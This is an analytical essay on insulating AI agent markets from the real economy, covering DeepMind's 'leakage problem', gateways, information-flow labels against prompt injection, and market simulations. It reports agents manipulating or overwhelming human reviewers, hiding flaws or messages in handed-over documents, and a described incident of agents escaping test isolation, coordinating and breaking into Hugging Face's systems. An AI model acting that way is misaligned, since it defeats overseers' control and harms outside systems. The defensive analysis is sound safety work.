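# Insulating AI Agent Markets from the Real Economy: The Leakage Problem

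## What the proposal says and where the conflict lies

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as calling software tools, sending messages and spending money. When many agents buy from, sell to and delegate work to one another across linked digital markets, they form an agent market, which some researchers also call a sandbox economy. Insulating an agent market means putting controls on network access, data, money and actions between it and the internet, the financial system and physical infrastructure. In December 2025, five researchers at Google DeepMind proposed insulation as a safety measure in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). They also described the difficulty with it, which they call the leakage problem. An agent market has economic value because it can affect the real world, but every channel through which it does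 so can also let harm out.

### Why anyone would want a boundary

Most work on AI safety assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to perform any task that humans routinely perform, will arrive as one model from one developer, who can test and correct it before release. Tomašev and colleagues think another route is plausible and neglected. General capability might first appear in a group of cooperating agents, none of which has it alone. They call this "patchwork AGI".

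The argument starts from the uneven skill of AI models, which may reason at doctoral level on a hard problem and then fail an easy one. Developers surround models with scaffolding, the program that gives a model its tools and a set way of working. Scaffolding that helps in one domain may hurt in others, so agents specialise. Price also encourages specialisation, since a firm rarely needs the most expensive model for a routine job. Communication standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to outside tools and data, then make it easier to find a missing skill and route work to it, and in a market an agent can buy that skill. The shift from a network of agents to a patchwork AGI might be slow, or it might come suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator, an agent that splits up tasks and assigns the parts. People might not recognise the shift at first, since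 tests of the individual agents would not show it.

This is a hypothesis, and some of the evidence for it is out of date. In 2025 the authors could point out that most models had a time horizon below three hours on software tasks. A time horizon is roughly the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. By May 2026 the research organisation METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Single models can now do some of the work that might once have needed a group. The idea still has supporters at Google. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, also hold that AGI may arrive through societies of agents. The argument for a boundary doesn't depend on this hypothesis. Agents far short of general intelligence can still collude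 or fail to coordinate in ways that nobody could predict from testing each one, and the authors intend their safeguards for those cases too.

### Insulation among the four layers

The proposal is defence in depth, with measures in four layers. The first, market design, sets the rules under which agents trade. Insulation is the first of its ten measures. Others include circuit breakers that slow or halt activity when risk indicators pass a threshold, cryptographic identities tied to each agent's legal owner, and contracts that withhold payment until the work passes a check. The second layer, baseline agent safety, sets entry requirements for individual agents, such as resistance to attack and a dependable way to shut them down. The third, monitoring and oversight, includes live tracking of systemic risk, human overseers with the power to intervene, and a search of the interaction network for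 clusters that may be becoming an "intelligence core". The fourth and outermost layer is regulation, which includes liability rules, standards, insurance and international agreements.

According to the authors, the layers together give robust protection even if any single measure fails, provided their failures are largely uncorrelated. Insulation may not meet this condition. People approve outputs in the first layer and watch the market in the third, and the authors warn that agents may manipulate or overload them in both roles. A group of agents that could do this to the people approving outputs could probably also do it to those watching the market.

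### Section 3.1.1, claim by claim

Section 3.1.1, on insulation, is about three hundred words long. It begins by saying that the market must operate in a controlled environment, apart from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. The authors want controls on resources and information as well as network firewalls.

Agents must get outside information through vetted API gateways instead of browsing the web directly. An API, or application programming interface, is a fixed set of requests that one program may make of another. An agent could request a company's latest annual filing through a gateway, but could not follow a link from the filing to an arbitrary site. The proposal does not specify who vets a gateway or against what standard. The only work it cites at this point, by Zhan and colleagues, concerns a privacy gateway for language models run by third parties,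 not a gateway that screens what agents read.

The proposal calls for human-in-the-loop verification of outputs, meaning that a person must approve an agent's action before it takes effect. Examples include code execution, financial transactions and external communications. The requirement applies before an output affects "real-world systems", so on a literal reading agents may trade freely among themselves and a person reviews only the actions that reach outside the market. That would limit the amount of review needed as long as such actions are rare.

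The authors then consider how tight the boundary should be. They think a complete air gap would protect robustly against "capability exfiltration" and against an emergent AGI manipulating the outside world. They do not define "capability exfiltration", but it seems to mean that a capable system, or the abilities it has acquired, escapes to where its overseers can no longer control it. They object that an air gap "limits economic realism" and prefer what they call a permeable sandbox, in which operators define, monitor and gate every input and output channel. They consider this more practical for both testing and operation.

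The leakage problem arises because the market's value comes from its ability to affect the real world, yet "every interaction channel can be seen as a potential vector for capability exfiltration", and so as a possible link in a cascade that ends in catastrophic failure. The definition does not distinguish between two kinds of harm that need different remedies. In a breach, something escapes by an unintended route, as when an agent exploits a flaw in a gateway and reaches the open internet. In a spillover, the harm passes through a permitted channel that is working as designed, as when agents' authorised trades together crash a price. Stronger gateways reduce breaches but do much less to prevent spillovers, because the operator has deliberately allowed the activity that causes them.

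The authors treat human verification as a necessary gate for consequential outputs but warn that it may not be enough, since a capable enough system might overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers. Two versions of the paper differ on what else could defeat review. In one, the reason is that agents act so fast that waiting for people may be infeasible if the market is to stay competitive. In the other, it is the volume of interactions. An operator can handle more volume by hiring more reviewers, but that does not make any one decision much faster.

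Section 3.1.1 closes with a call to build and evaluate several market designs, beginning with narrow, well-defined and controllable uses. The proposal is a short conceptual sketch with no implementation, experiment or cost estimate, and it sets no threshold above which an output counts as high-consequence. According to the paper's conclusion, many of its measures still need to be fully developed in practice. The framework is intended for a future large-scale web of agents, not for present systems. Similarly, according to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI (2026)*, a paper on open problems in the field, firewalls that mediate agents' data and tools that monitor agents as they run are not mature enough for confident use in the real world.

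In September 2025, four of the same researchers and three others proposed pilot markets that could serve as a first trial. These would manage a university campus's energy grid, a city's fleet of autonomous delivery vehicles or the water supply of a farming district. That earlier paper, *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), also supplies most of the vocabulary for discussing the boundary.

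### What "permeable" means

The September paper sorts agent markets by origin and permeability. A market is intentional if someone builds it for a purpose, such as safe experimentation, and spontaneous if it grows up as a side effect of many people adopting agents. Permeability is how much developments inside and outside the market can influence each other.

The axes are independent. An intentional, impermeable market resembles a laboratory, while early proposals for AI sandboxes were intentional and permeable. A spontaneous market could become partly impermeable if people and agents found it awkward to do business with each other. In a spontaneous and fully permeable market, agents simply take part in the existing economy, and Tomašev and colleagues expect something close to this unless people change course. They add that permeability results from people's collective choices and that no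 single actor controls it. If one company isolates its own agents, its competitors' agents will still trade in the wider economy.

The two papers use "permeable" differently. In the September paper, permeability measures influence, and appropriate guardrails can reduce it enough to make a permeable economy "relatively impermeable". In the December paper, a permeable sandbox already has a guardrail on every channel. A well-guarded market could therefore be relatively impermeable by the September definition and permeable by the December one.

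Three plainer terms avoid the confusion. A sealed market has no channel to the real world. A gated market has channels, and its operators define, monitor and control each of them. This is the December paper's permeable sandbox. In an open market, agents trade directly in the ordinary economy with no special boundary. "Permeability" can then keep the meaning it has in the September paper, and a gated market can be more or less permeable depending on how much its channels let through.

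### A worked example: the financial report

An example of cooperation in the December paper also shows the conflict. An orchestrator, agent A, must produce a financial analysis. It sends agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, agent D runs code on those figures to find trends, and A writes up the result. Tomašev and colleagues use the example to show that the group can do something no member can do alone, but they do not discuss what happens to the report once it leaves the market.

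Suppose the four agents work in a gated market on behalf of an investment firm, pay for some of their data, and may place a trade based on what they find. The gates in the table below all come from the December paper, some from section 3.1.1 and some from its other measures, but matching them to these channels is an extrapolation.

| Channel | What it is worth | What could go wrong | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
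| In: the firm's brief and portfolio data | Tells the agents what to analyse | A malicious request; confidential holdings spread to other agents | Identity tied to a legal owner; data access limited by each agent's registered role |
| In: news and filings | Keeps the report current | False figures; hidden instructions that take over the agent reading them | Vetted API gateway; screening of inputs |
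| Out: B's search queries | Needed to obtain any data | Queries reveal the firm's plans or carry data out | Monitoring at the gateway |
| Out: effects of D's code | Produces the trend analysis | Code alters or attacks outside systems | Local sandbox around D; human approval before outside effects |
| Out: payments for data | Buys better sources | Fraud or overspending | Human approval; contract that pays only after a check |
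| Out: the finished report | The thing the firm wants | A wrong conclusion; leaked client data | Human approval; an AI judge that tests the report against the task's terms |
| Out: a trade order | Turns the analysis into profit | Losses; many similar orders move a price together | Human approval; certified agents only; circuit breakers |

Even a gate that works costs money, as the news channel shows. An attacker can plant instructions in a web page or a database entry, and an agent that retrieves the text may trust it and follow them. Since B passes its findings on, one such document could affect all four agents. A gateway that served only official filings would block most planted instructions, but it would also block the news. B would then have the same material as every rival's agent, and firms pay for search partly to find sources that nobody had thought to vet.

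B's queries raise a different problem. A search brings information in, but each request also sends information out. If a query counts as an external communication, a person has to approve every search, and the report takes days. If it does not, B can send information out without human approval. Section 3.1.1 does not specify which applies. Work inside the market would also be slowed, because the authors elsewhere propose dividing it into sub-markets with firewalls between them. In their example, an agent in a code-execution sub-market is not allowed to call one in a data-access sub-market directly and has to go through a slow, monitored gateway. D would have to go through that gateway whenever it needed another figure from B.

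The channels also differ in how much the firm would lose by closing them. If the agents cannot make payments, they lose some sources but can still write a report. If they cannot send trade orders, a human trader can read the report and place the order by hand, though more slowly. If the report cannot leave, the firm gets nothing from the agents' work. Yet the report is hard to check before it leaves, because a reviewer can look for stray client data fairly quickly but may have to redo much of the analysis to know whether the conclusion is right.

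Suppose the reviewer passes a report that is honest but mistaken, and the firm sells its shares in a sound company. This is a spillover, because no agent escaped and every gate worked as designed. Closing the trade channel would not have prevented it, because the influence left the market through a person who read the report. The authors come close to this point when they discuss patchwork AGI. They say that people, perhaps unaware of the wider context, might form part of the collective and give it abilities the agents lack, such as legal standing or established trust. A trader who acts on the agents' report is in roughly that position, and may well be the same person whose approval serves as a gate.

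## Sealed, gated or open: the case for each

The case for sealing an agent market is mostly that it may be a good place to test how agents behave before anyone depends on them. A sealed market is pointless as a place to do business, because a firm that lets nothing out of it cannot lose money on a mistaken report or profit from a sound one.

### Sealed markets as laboratories

Agents in a group may defraud one another, exploit weaker agents or set off a crash. In a sealed market this does not harm outsiders, but Tomašev and colleagues point out in their September paper that the same behaviour becomes real fraud and economic harm once the market is permeable. They expect practice to differ by sector, so agents might have to pass through a sealed market before doing high-risk work but not before doing low-risk work.

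Two closed simulations from 2026 illustrate what researchers can learn from such a laboratory. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) built two small markets run by language models. In one, five firms sell the same good to fifty simulated consumers for 365 simulated days. Each firm starts with 500 units of cash, pays 1 for every item it stocks and 2 a day in overheads, and sets its own price. Each consumer looks at a limited number of firms and buys from the cheapest. A firm that runs out of cash leaves the market permanently.

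When consumers compared three firms at a time, 87 per cent of the firms run by Google's Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, as did 67 per cent of those run by OpenAI's GPT 5.4. These firms undercut each other until they were selling below cost, and prices then rose to more than three times cost. In the same market, none of the firms run by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt, and their prices settled at about twice cost. Each figure comes from three runs, with fifteen firms in total, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap between models is large.

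Karten and colleagues then instructed some firms to keep their prices above cost whatever their competitors did. When all five Gemini firms had this instruction, bankruptcies fell to 7 per cent. But giving consumers more information made the price war worse. When they could compare all five firms, more than 65 per cent of firms failed whichever model ran them, even if every firm had the instruction.

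The other market has twelve sellers and twelve buyers of used cars, and one fraudster controls several of the sellers. The fraudster sells only poor cars and lists them as better ones. Buyers rate sellers after each purchase. When a false seller's rating falls below 0.3, the fraudster replaces it with a new one rated 0.8. The fraudster took less than 5 per cent of revenue with three false sellers, and between 10 and 17 per cent with nine. Honest trade suffered too, because buyers grew wary and bid about six times a round instead of ten.

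The researchers also looked for a remedy by training a fairly small model (nine billion parameters) to keep the simulation's first market stable. When firms run by this model took part, 68 per cent of the ordinary competitors survived, compared with none before training. But the model's opponents in training never changed their strategy, so nobody knows how it would do against firms that learn to exploit it.

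In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) studied a larger economy, a simulation of the Lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, in which 100 agents worked shifts, ran businesses and set prices. The map held 762 businesses, and the software accounted for every rupee. Of 98 runs, 91 passed the researchers' checks. Most covered two simulated weeks and the longest covered 26.

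Money entered this economy and then largely stopped moving. A twelvefold rise in tourist arrivals multiplied business revenue by 4.62, because 1.50 times as many businesses made sales and each took in 3.07 times as much. Wages did not measurably rise or fall, and owners changed the prices of only about 0.3 per cent of 3,981 menu items. The researchers also gave 5,000 rupees to each of 20 randomly chosen agents. Almost two simulated weeks later, 96.7 per cent of the money was still unspent, whereas human households typically spend 20 to 50 per cent of a windfall.

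Some of this stickiness comes from the design, since every menu started with fixed prices and the agents hardly ever used the tool for changing them. Even so, an economy in which extra demand never reaches wages is a serious failure, and the sealed test revealed it without depriving real workers of a raise. The study also shows how easy it is to misread a sealed test. When Regmi and colleagues swapped the underlying model, every outcome they measured changed. Run length also mattered, and a regulator relying on the two-week runs would have concluded that the distribution of wealth was fixed. The correlation between the agents' starting and final wealth rankings was 0.964 after two weeks, but it was 0.832 after 12 weeks and 0.752 in the single 26-week run.

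### How far a sealed test can be trusted

The December paper criticised full insulation for limiting economic realism, and a September 2026 study gives that criticism some support. In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (2026) re-examined their own simulation of a buyer agent and a seller agent negotiating a hotel booking. They had tested two rules that a platform might impose. One blocked questions about the buyer's budget, urgency and alternatives, and the other stopped sellers from including optional extras, such as breakfast, in the compulsory price.

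In the first comparison, welfare (the buyer's and seller's combined gains) was higher under the rules by 87.4, 35.0 and 28.8 units across three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. But the sellers under the rules had also used a different offer form, which let buyers choose extras individually. When Zhu and Chang gave both groups the same form and the same method of choosing, the effects became +7.2, −13.9 and +23.8, and only the negative figure was clearly different from zero. They then repeated the four negotiations with the largest gains, and the average gain fell from 229 to 37.6, with a margin of error that included zero.

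The sellers were a problem too. In a small check, the seller earned less when told to pursue profit harder than it did under the standard instruction. When Zhu and Chang replaced the language model with scripted sellers, the rules reduced welfare if the seller maximised profit and increased it if the seller forced wasteful bundles on buyers. So the value of the rules depends on how real sellers behave, which the simulation had assumed. Zhu and Chang conclude only that their experiment could not establish whether the rules work.

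This matters for sealed markets because they produce only knowledge. An operator who adopted the two hotel rules because of the first result would have relied on them for protection that came largely from the offer form.

Defenders of sealed testing can answer that the fault lay in the experiment, not the seal. Zhu and Chang found it by running more closed trials, which cost little and put no real travellers at risk. Letting the agents book real hotels would not have removed the difference between the two forms. This answer is good but incomplete, because no sealed market contains attackers with real money to gain or customers who will complain when the room is wrong.

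Tomašev and colleagues put the limit more bluntly in the September paper: "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless". They were discussing separate currencies for agents, which would still have to connect with ordinary markets. The remark is true of an economy that is supposed to do useful work, but it is not an argument against a sealed market used for experiments. The same paper lists safe experimentation among the reasons for building one.

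### A gated market in one office

Supporters of gated markets want real consequences, but on a scale small enough for mistakes to be tolerable. The campus, delivery and water pilots in the September paper would run inside regulatory sandboxes, where firms, researchers and regulators test a system together under supervision and with limits on its size. Participants could stress-test the infrastructure, watch for hostile behaviour and measure whether the market's rules produce fair results. Tomašev and colleagues consider this evidence essential before any large deployment.

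Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small working example, a week-long market among 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each volunteer about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what price. A Claude agent with a $100 budget then posted listings and haggled for them on the company's Slack. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people later exchanged the goods in person, including snowboards, books and ping-pong balls.

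Once bargaining began in Project Deal, the agents made deals without consulting the people they represented or getting anyone's approval, and Anthropic had promised the volunteers that the exchanges would go ahead. The project therefore lacked the human verification that the December proposal asks for. Anthropic says it does not think agents should operate this way in the real world.

Only Anthropic employees could join, and the agents traded only in designated Slack channels. The budget capped what anyone could lose. Anthropic settled each account afterwards with a gift card, adjusted for purchases and sales, so no agent needed access to a bank account. People also had to carry the goods themselves. These boundaries kept any harm small but did not prevent bad purchases, such as when one employee ended up with the same model of snowboard he already owned.

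Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, and only one led to real exchanges. The other three were in effect sealed markets, while the first was gated. In two of the sealed markets, each participant had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is even-handed. In a real market, the people with weaker agents would have lost money without noticing. Sealed testing revealed this disadvantage while keeping the losses on paper, which is an argument for using it.

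Much of what made the office market safe would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. The participants were volunteers who worked together and knew they would meet to hand over the goods, so cheating would have been awkward. Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. It warns that companies may learn to design offers for agents' attention, and that attackers may trick agents into revealing secrets or taking unwanted actions. It also notes that the legal framework for such trade does not yet exist; the office market relied on the employer's promise instead. Exchanging goods in person was reasonable for 186 deals averaging about $22, but would be impractical for a national market.

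A successful gated market becomes harder to insulate as it grows, even if every gate keeps working. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent market's insulation depends partly on how much of all economic activity passes through it. People outside might not notice the collapse of a market that handles $4,000, but they would notice if it handled a tenth of a country's trade, because they would have come to rely on it. The usual reply is to expand in steps and stop when trouble appears, which assumes that trouble will appear while the market is still small enough to stop.

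### Open markets and the institutions they need

Many of the expected gains from agents come from letting strangers' agents deal with each other. Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025), in *The Agentic Economy*, give the example of someone who stays with a mediocre tax preparer because switching would mean explaining her finances again. An assistant agent that knew her situation could explain it to many firms' agents and compare their offers. If many customers did this, platforms that now earn fees by matching buyers to sellers would lose some of their power.

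Rothschild and colleagues, all at Microsoft, distinguish between what agents are able to say to each other and whom they are allowed to talk to. Better language models take care of the first, but market power and governance decide the second. The result could be a set of "agentic walled gardens", each run by a dominant company like an app store, or an open web that any agent can join. The researchers expect more competition and innovation from the open web, but they accept that walled gardens could filter out fraud, help people find good agents and insure against mistakes. An open web would need shared standards and some other source of trust and security. They leave the choice to the reader, and because the walls they discuss are commercial, their analysis offers little guidance on catastrophic risk.

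*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) examines the institutions that might supply this trust. Human markets also consist largely of strangers, and they work because people have legal identities and track records, and courts enforce contracts. A company must register with a state before it can sue or be sued there. Agents have no equivalent, and the paper considers two ways to provide one. The law could tie every agent to a registered person or company that is responsible for everything the agent does, or it could treat agents somewhat like corporations, with their own assets that a court could seize.

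The two economists themselves describe difficulties with both routes. Courts rarely hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control, and an instruction as general as "go make $1 million" leaves much of what an agent might do unforeseeable. An agent with its own assets can pay damages only up to the value of those assets. Records let traders avoid cheats, but a permanent blacklist might exclude an agent for one accidental breach.

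Such institutions would have helped in the used-car market in *Agent Bazaar*, where the fraudster prospered by discarding identities with bad reputations. A register that tied all its identities to one legal owner would have exposed the trick. The register would not have stopped the price war, because those firms were honest and every buyer knew who they were. Liability also applies only after the damage, which can happen quickly. Hadfield and Koh cite the flash crash of 2010, which wiped out roughly $1 trillion in 15 minutes and was probably made worse by automated trading.

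Perhaps for this reason, Hadfield and Koh's list of possible institutions includes some that resemble gates. Governments might license agents for work in law, finance or critical infrastructure. They might also require developers to build agents that trade only on approved platforms, where others can monitor them. Hadfield and Koh even ask whether some agents might be too dangerous to admit to markets at all. They argue for building institutions but leave open how far those institutions could replace sealing agent markets off from the real economy.

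### Why no single operator can set the boundary

An example shows why Tomašev and colleagues call permeability a collective property. Suppose companies A and B each run a market in which agents book travel. Both require a person to approve every booking, which takes an hour. Then B drops the requirement, and its agents book in seconds. A's users keep losing seats while they wait for approval, so they move to B, and hotels follow them. The table gives invented profits for each combination of choices. If both companies drop the requirement, each earns less than if both keep it, because the resulting fraud and crashes drive travellers away from agents altogether.

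| | B stays strict | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| A stays strict | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns 1, B earns 7 |
| A loosens | A earns 7, B earns 1 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

A earns more by loosening whatever B does. It gets 7 instead of 5 if B stays strict, and 3 instead of 1 if B loosens. The same is true for B, so both loosen and earn 3, though both would earn 5 if they stayed strict. If A holds out on principle, it does little to make the agent economy safer or less permeable, because nearly all the trade then passes through B. A crash there will hurt hotels and travellers who never used B.

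The trap depends on the payoffs, which law can change. If a court or regulator charged a loosened market 3 for the harm it caused, a company would earn 4 by loosening when it could earn 5 by staying strict, or 0 when it could earn 1, so both companies would stay strict. Liability, described above as an alternative to walls, would then keep the walls up. The September paper mentions a blunter measure, a ban on transactions with unregistered agents. The December paper deals with a similar race among agents, where safety checks add cost and delay. Tomašev and colleagues suggest certificates that let safer agents charge more, though they admit that it is not always possible to estimate the costs and risks of a complex task in advance.

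The September paper also warns against walled gardens. It recommends open standards so that agents from any provider can find one another, negotiate and trade securely. This conflicts with a proposal for insulation unless the wall surrounds the agent economy as a whole and agents move freely inside it. But then faults can spread freely too, which is why the December paper recommends firewalls between sub-markets.

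Barriers around a market may also be hard to maintain. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) argues that an agent can operate a website much as a human visitor does, so a platform cannot easily keep agents out by withholding a programming interface. The paper presents this as a benefit because it helps services work together, but notes that improvised connections may create security holes. For the operator of a gated market, closing the official channels may therefore not be enough.

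Two factual questions underlie these disagreements. One is whether operators can build channels that agents cannot break through and that do not pass on a crash. The other is whether people can tell which outputs are safe to release at the speed and volume of an agent market. Someone who doubts both has good reason to keep agents in the laboratory. The case for gated markets depends on fairly favourable answers to both. Open markets can do without the gates, but someone still has to establish afterwards what an agent did and who should pay for it.

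## Can the channels be made safe?

Even a perfect technical barrier around an agent market would stop only breaches, not spillovers, which come from activity the operator has allowed. If agents' authorised sales caused an asset's price to crash, pension funds that had never used the market could lose money even though no agent had breached the barrier.

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) makes a similar distinction for test environments in general. Permissions and virtual machines can support a claim that a system is isolated, but other safety claims need their own evidence. The paper also says that a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. By that rule, an operator with excellent proof of isolation but no evidence about the market's effect on prices could say very little about whether the trade channel is safe.

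### Gateways, local sandboxes and labels

To guard against breaches, the December paper proposes vetted gateways and a separate sandbox for each agent inside the larger one. An agent could deal with the rest of the market only after passing local safety checks. If one agent ran malicious code, the damage should not spread to the others. Tomašev and colleagues concede that strict containment of a single agent may not be fully achievable.

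Gateways and local sandboxes control where data comes from and where code runs, but they do not track the data afterwards. For example, a gateway will let in an article containing hidden instructions if it comes from an approved news service. Information-flow control is meant to address this by labeling every piece of data and passing the label on to whatever an agent makes from that data.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual rules for labelling data. One label records whether data is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything made from both is untrusted (U ⊔ T = U). Another records who may read the data. If only the firm and its bank may read one file, and only the firm and its broker may read another, then only the firm may read a report based on both. Before an agent uses a tool, a program checks the labels. It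 might allow a payment only if the decision to pay was based on trusted data, or an email only if every recipient may read the contents.

A language model makes this difficult because it reads everything in its context together. Once it has read one untrusted web page, all its later decisions count as untrusted. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, a system that avoids this problem by using two models. A planner sees the user's request and decides which tools to use. The tools' results go into sealed variables, which the planner can pass along but cannot read. A second model, working in isolation, reads the contents and extracts what the plan needs, such as the net income in a company's filing. If the filing also contains an instruction to email the firm's portfolio to a stranger, the planner never sees it, so the plan has no such step.

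The drawback is that the plan cannot depend on what the tools find. If the filing mentions a lawsuit, the agent cannot look up the court record unless the plan already provided for it. A similar system, FIDES, lets the agent open a sealed variable, but then treats the agent's whole context as untrusted and restricts what the agent may do.

### What the labels cost

Researchers usually test how these defences affect an agent's performance on AgentDojo, a set of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which some of the data contains planted instructions. Kolluri and colleagues give a single figure for CaMeL and FIDES, a loss of up to 30 per cent in completed tasks. They consider the usual comparison unfair because it credits the undefended agent with tasks in which a careful user would have had to approve several of its actions. When they counted those approvals, a basic form of information-flow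 control reduced them by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. An agent that knew its own labels and planned around them reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES.

Another test gave a worse result. In *SPA* (2026), an agent that plans first fell for only four of 949 attacks even without labels. Adding labels stopped those four as well, but the share of tasks completed fell from 53 to 29 per cent. The label check ended about half of all trials, typically because the plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted input. That is a large loss for stopping four attacks, but the test may understate the benefit of labels because its attacks were written in advance, whereas a determined attacker would adapt to the defence. Information-flow control also costs money. *SPIDES* (2026), which covers agents that use a web browser, puts the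 cost of a task at $0.37 to $1.42 with it and $0.17 to $0.66 without it.

Some of the lost work comes from crude labelling. The standard method passes on the labels of every input, including those that had no influence on the result. *Sightline* (2026) keeps only the labels of inputs that flow into an action. On AgentDojo, this removed more unnecessary labels than six of seven alternatives did, and no attack passed a check for untrusted data. But it also dropped the labels in a small share of attack cases, so it makes the agent more useful but weakens a guarantee that was supposed to be absolute.

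Even accurate labels cause a problem for the investment firm, which wanted agents so that they could act on the news. The report draws on news from the open web, so it is untrusted, and so is any decision to trade on it. A rule that only trusted decisions may move money would block the trade or send it to a person for approval.

The guarantee also has limits. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which tests a similar agent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, reports further holes in CaMeL's defences and says that certain kinds of task require softening those defences. More important for a market, Kolluri and colleagues, like earlier work of this kind, assume that the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy and that only the data may be hostile. Labels can protect an honest agent from a poisoned article, but an agent market would also contain strangers' agents, some of which might look for a way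 around the controls, and gateways that might have flaws that labels don't repair.

Labels also spread when agents work together. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents that divided up tasks of up to 20 steps. Once an agent handled sensitive data, everything it did afterwards was labelled sensitive, and nothing could lower the label. They measured the share of steps labelled sensitive, since a strict policy might block those steps.

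The best arrangement in the simulation let agents that depended on each other communicate directly. With five agents and four sensitive steps out of 20, routing messages through a central hub raised the share of sensitive steps by about 5 percentage points compared with that arrangement. A hierarchy added about 4 points and a ring about 3. Connecting every agent to every other added nothing, but it creates many more links to monitor, with 10 for five agents and 190 for twenty. Giving the sensitive tools to a few particular agents also helped, which supports the December paper's idea of registered roles. No arrangement removed the problem. The simulation used no live agents, so the directions of these effects are more reliable than their sizes.

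The result counts somewhat against the December paper's plan to divide the market into sub-markets and route requests between them through a monitored gateway, because a gateway is a kind of hub. If it stores what passes through it, as the hub in the simulation does, it collects everybody's labels. A gateway with no memory would avoid this, but it could not detect an agent leaking a file a few words at a time.

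### How the risks add up

Even good channels become risky in large numbers. Suppose a market has 20 channels, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in any month, and the failures are independent. The chance that all 20 hold for a month is 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent, so the chance of at least one failure is about 18 per cent. Over a year, that chance rises to about 91 per cent. To reduce the market's monthly risk to 1 per cent, the operator would have to cut each channel's monthly failure rate to about 0.05 per cent, a twentieth of what it was. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often the channels of a real agent market fail.

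Channels probably do not fail independently, because they often share infrastructure, such as a cloud provider, a login system or the software that runs the gateways. Suppose the only danger were a fault in shared gateway software, again with a 1 per cent chance each month. The monthly chance of any failure would then be 1 per cent instead of 18, but all 20 channels would fail together. The average number of channels failing each month would be the same. An operator might well prefer frequent small failures to a rare one that opens every channel, because people can repair one channel while the others hold.

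Shared faults can only weaken a layered defence. Suppose a harmful action has to get past three safeguards, and each misses one such action in 20. If they fail independently, one action in 8,000 gets through. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that a single flaw disables all three, the risk rises to about 1 per cent, some 80 times higher. The December paper's layered defence therefore depends on the paper's condition that failures be largely uncorrelated. Agents make this condition harder to meet, because one that discovers a weakness can tell the others.

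### Keeping groups of agents apart

Separating groups of agents from one another can limit the damage from a breach. The idea rests on a guess that the tasks that need the most intelligence often need the least contact with the world. In the irrigation pilot that the September paper suggests, a large group of agents working in isolation could devise methods of forecasting demand and hand over only a short document. A smaller group would adapt the methods to the district's canals, and two or three agents would open and close the sluices each day. The group with the most combined ability would then have the fewest channels, and the agents that controlled the water would have little combined ability.

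The document is still a channel. The large group could use it to hide a flaw in its method for the smaller groups to exploit later, or a message that a human reader would miss. An operator could reduce this danger by keeping the large group ignorant of human affairs and shutting down the small groups before they report back, though this would probably reduce performance. Competition also tempts operators to make the group with access to the world a little larger or more capable than a rival's. And in a market, unlike in the irrigation project, agents create value by dealing with one another, so strict separation would stop trade as well as collusion.

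Separation also has to hold in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped test environments meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents also coordinated with one another when they were supposed to work separately. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part and that OpenAI did not know of the breach until about a week later.

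The incident shows that a leading AI developer can wrongly believe for days that its environments are isolated. The agents also shared what they discovered, which is evidence against assuming that failures are independent. The incident does not show how often a gated market would fail. It occurred during a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards, in which the agents' task was to exploit software weaknesses. Some of the problems may have been impossible to solve by legitimate means. Agents that book hotels would have less reason to attack the systems around them, although a market would give some of them, or their owners, a financial motive and much more time.

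### A currency for agents

In their September paper, Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents their own currency to guard against spillovers. Agents would use it to pay each other at high speed, and a regulated exchange, perhaps with some human oversight, would connect it to ordinary money. Owners could use the exchange to buy their agents computing time or a budget for actions in the real world. The researchers claim only partial insulation for this design. They also mention community currencies, which some designers would keep local by banning exchange or capping it at a low limit, so that the benefits stay in the community.

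A daily limit on converting agent credits into ordinary money would slow the spread of a financial crash. Suppose firms hold credits worth $500 million and can withdraw a combined total of no more than $2 million a day. If the credits lose half their value, the firms cannot quickly move hundreds of millions into ordinary markets. But they are still $250 million poorer, and those that had counted the credits as savings may cut wages or default on loans. If firms expect the exchange to close, they will rush to withdraw first, as depositors do in a bank run. The limit also makes the credits less useful in good times, because a firm whose agents earn $10 million would need at least five days to withdraw it.

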